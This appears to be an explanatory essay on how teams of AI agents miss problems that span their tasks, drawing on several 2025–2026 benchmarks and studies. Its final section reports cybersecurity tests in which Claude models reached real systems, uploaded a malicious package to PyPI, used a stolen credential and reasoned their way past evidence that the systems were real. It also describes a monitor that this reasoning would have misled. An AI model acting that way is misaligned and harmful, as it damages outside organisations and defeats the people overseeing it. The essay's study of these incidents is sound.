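Full records would have helped in several of these cases. The team that measured the cold boosters on Challenger's launch pad could have read about the previous night's argument over the O-rings. The engineers who ran the Crater model for Columbia could have learned from the California team that used it before them. But some of the proposals for splitting work depend on each worker seeing little of it. If developers give every worker the full record, each can look for combined dangers, but each also becomes more like the powerful reasoner that the division was meant to avoid. Limiting what workers see is also risky, because someone could deliberately split a harmful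 job so that no worker recognizes its purpose.

Copies of an AI model are least useful for checking each other. If three checkers each miss a tenth of all errors and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. Suppose instead that the model never notices 5 percent of errors, and that each copy misses 5 percent of the rest at random. One copy then misses about 10 percent of errors. Three copies together miss about 5 percent, and so do 100 copies. Ariane 5 had a backup guidance unit in case the main one failed, but both ran the same software, and the backup had shut down a fraction of a second before the main unit did.

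Using different AI models or people as checkers should reduce this problem, but only if they don't share the mistaken assumption. Boeing and the FAA had separate staffs but still shared the four-second assumption.

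## Do teams of AI agents miss problems that span their tasks?

Teams of AI agents often miss such problems, at least when nobody is responsible for combining the agents' work. Agents are language models that can work through many steps by themselves, running programs or sending messages. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers found that teams of agents failed many tasks that a single agent could do, but that fairly simple changes to how the teams shared information removed much of the difference in performance. These experiments measured whether teams completed their tasks, not whether they caused harm.

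### Groups of models with scattered clues

Hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group holds only some of the facts, are easy to repeat with language models. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such experiments.

In one task, four agents have to choose a safe destination in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out this route, but together they mean the bridge will probably flood. The other two agents' clues rule out the tunnel to East Town in a similar way, so the right answer is North Hill.

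The researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time on average. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time, so weak individual reasoning explains little of the failure. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 percent in groups and about 98 percent alone. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups, and some versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 Mini.

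Li and colleagues tried several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents had kept their clues to themselves or had shared them but missed their significance.

| How the group worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
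| Each agent reveals all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents mostly drew the right conclusion once they had all the facts. In free discussion, however, they tended to agree early on the answer favored by the facts every agent already knew. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right only 47 percent of the time even when the researchers told them to share everything.

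People pooled what they knew somewhat better than GPT-4.1 did. On the same three tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when the model had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap for people and 31 percent for the model.

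Larger groups of agents did worse. Groups of three were right 51 percent of the time, and groups of seven 2 percent. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and groups of seven had only five tasks.

HiddenBench probably exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents did badly with partial information and well with all of it. The tested models also date from 2025. On the other hand, agents can easily share everything they know when it amounts to a dozen sentences, and an engineering project involves far more information. *Consilience* (2026), a proposal for controlling how such groups communicate, still treats the problem as unsolved and notes that existing methods work well mainly when agents already share most of their information.

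### Two agents editing the same program

Software is a closer match to engineering, because the parts have to work together and a computer can test the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. Each task calls for two new features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Two agents build one feature each. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but the two can exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have one agent build both features.

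Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing the same total work. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

Some of that decline would be expected if each extra agent added a feature that could fail. If two independent, equally reliable features have a 68.6 percent chance of both working, each works about 83 percent of the time, so three would all work 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The larger teams succeeded less often than this.

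The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which led to fewer clashes when the researchers merged the code but did not significantly raise the success rate. They used the messages mostly to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned a cause to each. The last column of this table compares those causes with what happened in the engineering disasters.

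| Cause | Share of failures | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent explained its plan clearly, but the other worked as if it hadn't | 42% | People don't heed a warning |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | People rely on an assurance that is false |
| The agents didn't exchange information they needed | 26% | Nobody combines the pieces |

Only about a quarter of these failures were fragmented understanding in the strict sense. More often, an agent received the relevant information but didn't act on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that the other's plan would cause a conflict, and the other repeated the plan and carried it out. Thiokol's managers also overrode a warning before the Challenger launch, but they had a motive the agent lacked, which was to please their customer, NASA.

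One difficulty was that neither agent could see the other's copy of the program, so neither could check the other's claim that a piece of code was finished. The researchers suggest that agents exchange things a partner can verify, such as the exact definition of a function.

In May 2026 CooperBench (2026) posted results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, with about 640 attempts for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
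|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | 56% |
| Two agents share their code as they work | 51% |
| Two agents share notes and a task list, and one of them leads | 61% |

The difference between one agent and an unled pair is now small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better model, because the agents could now also see each other's code. That access created a new problem in about a third of cases, when the two agents copied from each other until they had identical versions, which could be missing one of the features.

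In the teams with a leader, the lead agent kept working for about two minutes after its partner had finished, combining the two features and rerunning the tests. This integration took about as long as the partner's whole share of the work. When the researchers removed the shared notes in a smaller test, the number of successes fell from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46.

Most of the failures in these tests were not dangerous, because the combined code was too broken for any test to start, and nobody is likely to put such a program into service. This happened in 72 percent of failed attempts by unled pairs and 87 percent of those by led teams. The more worrying failures, in which the program ran but failed a test, occurred in about 14 percent of all attempts by unled pairs and 5 percent of all attempts by led teams. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes within one feature. The rest resemble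 interaction hazards, which someone who had tested each feature separately might have missed.

### What can a list of failures show?

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that they eventually collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems for running such teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a breakdown based on some 200 records. About 42 percent of the failures came from poor specifications, such as unclear roles, 21 percent from inadequate checking of the results, and 37 percent from agents working at cross purposes.

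Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if they are badly structured. Their own attempts to improve the structure had limited success. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes an early version of the study, reports that clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem by themselves.

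Counting the causes of failure has the same weakness as studying only disasters. It can't show that teams fail more than single agents do, or that a particular kind of team is safer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use the list of causes to predict which failures a given design will have. A newer list, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also covers only attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

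### Does a coordinator stop errors from spreading?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative, controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, office work and programming. They ran each model alone and in four kinds of team, giving every arrangement the same tools and roughly the same total computation.

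| Arrangement | How the agents worked | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent did everything | 46.6% |
| Independent team | Agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers without comparing them | 37.0% |
| Peer team | Agents debated until they agreed | 47.7% |
| Coordinated team | One agent assigned the work and checked the results | 46.3% |
| Mixed team | A coordinator, plus direct messages between the others | 45.2% |

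On average, teams that communicated did about as well as one agent, and the team with no integration did clearly worse. But results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, coordinated teams scored 63.1 percent and single agents 34.9 percent. One agent could study the news while others read company filings or looked at operations, and these jobs hardly affected each other until the coordinator combined their results.

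Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft was the opposite, since each step depended on the one before. Single agents succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent for the best kind of team and 17.0 percent for independent teams. Part of this gap arose because the average attempt used only about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a team that used many of them for messages had few left for thinking. The gap might be smaller if teams could use more tokens.

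The most robust result was that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 was a later exception, since it passed 56 percent of the programming tasks alone but still did better in teams with a leader.

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures come from records of the agents' work and measure how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more answers they got wrong. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 percent that single agents failed. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements.

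The paper's omission rate, which measures how often agents failed to use a fact that had already been established, is more relevant to fragmented understanding. It was 24.1 percent in independent teams and 8.3 percent in coordinated ones. When the coordinated agents could also message each other directly, coordination failures rose from 1.8 percent to 12.4 percent.

A coordinator also has to work out what each agent needs to know. In June 2026, PerspectiveGap tested whether models could write separate instructions for each member of a team without including information meant for others. The best of 27 models passed 62 percent of the time.

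### Where divided work has succeeded

The programming-puzzle experiment that John Wentworth cited against dividing up thinking also had some successes. Ought (2018) started it as a short exploratory project, called Relay, to see how people would split up problems if nobody imposed a method on them. The puzzles were like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical questions that usually require a short program, and each turn lasted about ten minutes.

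In Relay, a participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading the notes, and got furthest when the notes ended with a clear next step. One puzzle, for example, needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a person could write without understanding anything else about the puzzle. A prime checker has a simple specification that other parts can rely on, so this kind of piece should be safe to separate. Relay was too informal to show how many problems contain such pieces.

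Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, chose a problem that consists entirely of such pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake spoils the solution. The researchers used GPT-4.1 Mini, a small and cheap model, and gave each agent one move:

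1. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current position of every disk and the previous move.
2. It replies with the next move and the new position.
3. The system throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since these are often signs of confusion.
4. Other agents answer the same question, until one answer is three votes ahead.
5. The system passes the winning position to the next agent.

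The agents got every move right. If p is the chance that one reply is correct, k the lead an answer needs and s the number of moves, the chance of a perfect solution is at least:

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each reply is correct 99.9 percent of the time, a perfect solution is practically impossible without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent.

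The formula assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which was roughly true here. In a trial, the model ran twice on 10,000 sample moves and got no move wrong both times. But a few moves in the full solution were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If most of the replies for that move had contained the same mistake, the mistake would have won the vote.

The experiment is impressive evidence that agents can follow a long procedure without error. It does not test fragmented understanding, because every agent received the right strategy and the complete position, so none had information that could have changed another's answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the strategy and that some important problems may not break up this way. They also suggest that narrow tasks would make AI easier to audit and contain, but they did not test this.

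Large programs are harder to divide because their parts interact more. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 Claude agents had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the core of the Linux operating system. At first all the agents got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of Linux's files and the new compiler for the rest, so that each agent could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

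These were interaction hazards, and the agents could find them because they could compare their results with those of a finished compiler. Few projects have a correct version to compare with.

### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations during tests. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident. Unlike the team experiments, these tests did real harm. But each run involved a single copy of Claude, so they are evidence of danger from AI agents, not from dividing work among them.

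In each test, a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the environment. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The same organization, or even the same employee, may have written the instructions and set up the network, so this may not have been a failure between two people. One outside partner built all four tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration inside a third party's environment.

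The division between Anthropic and its partner is clearer. Anthropic ran these models without the anti-hacking safeguards it uses in its public products. This is standard in such tests, but it is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers, which depended on an environment another organization had built. Someone could have checked this quickly by trying to open a public website from inside the test. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

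The faulty setup explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' conduct was also misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

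In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

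Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its surroundings were real, although in most replays it kept going.

Better communication between the organizations would not have fixed this behavior. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

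Anthropic showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history that led up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the results came from a real system. The original copy had the most information but judged worst, so it did not go wrong for lack of information that another party held. Its failure is closer to the normalization of deviance than to fragmented understanding, because copies without the history recognized the danger more easily than the copy that had it.

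The same problem can affect a checker. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that looked at the raw results before reading the model's explanation of them might have done better.
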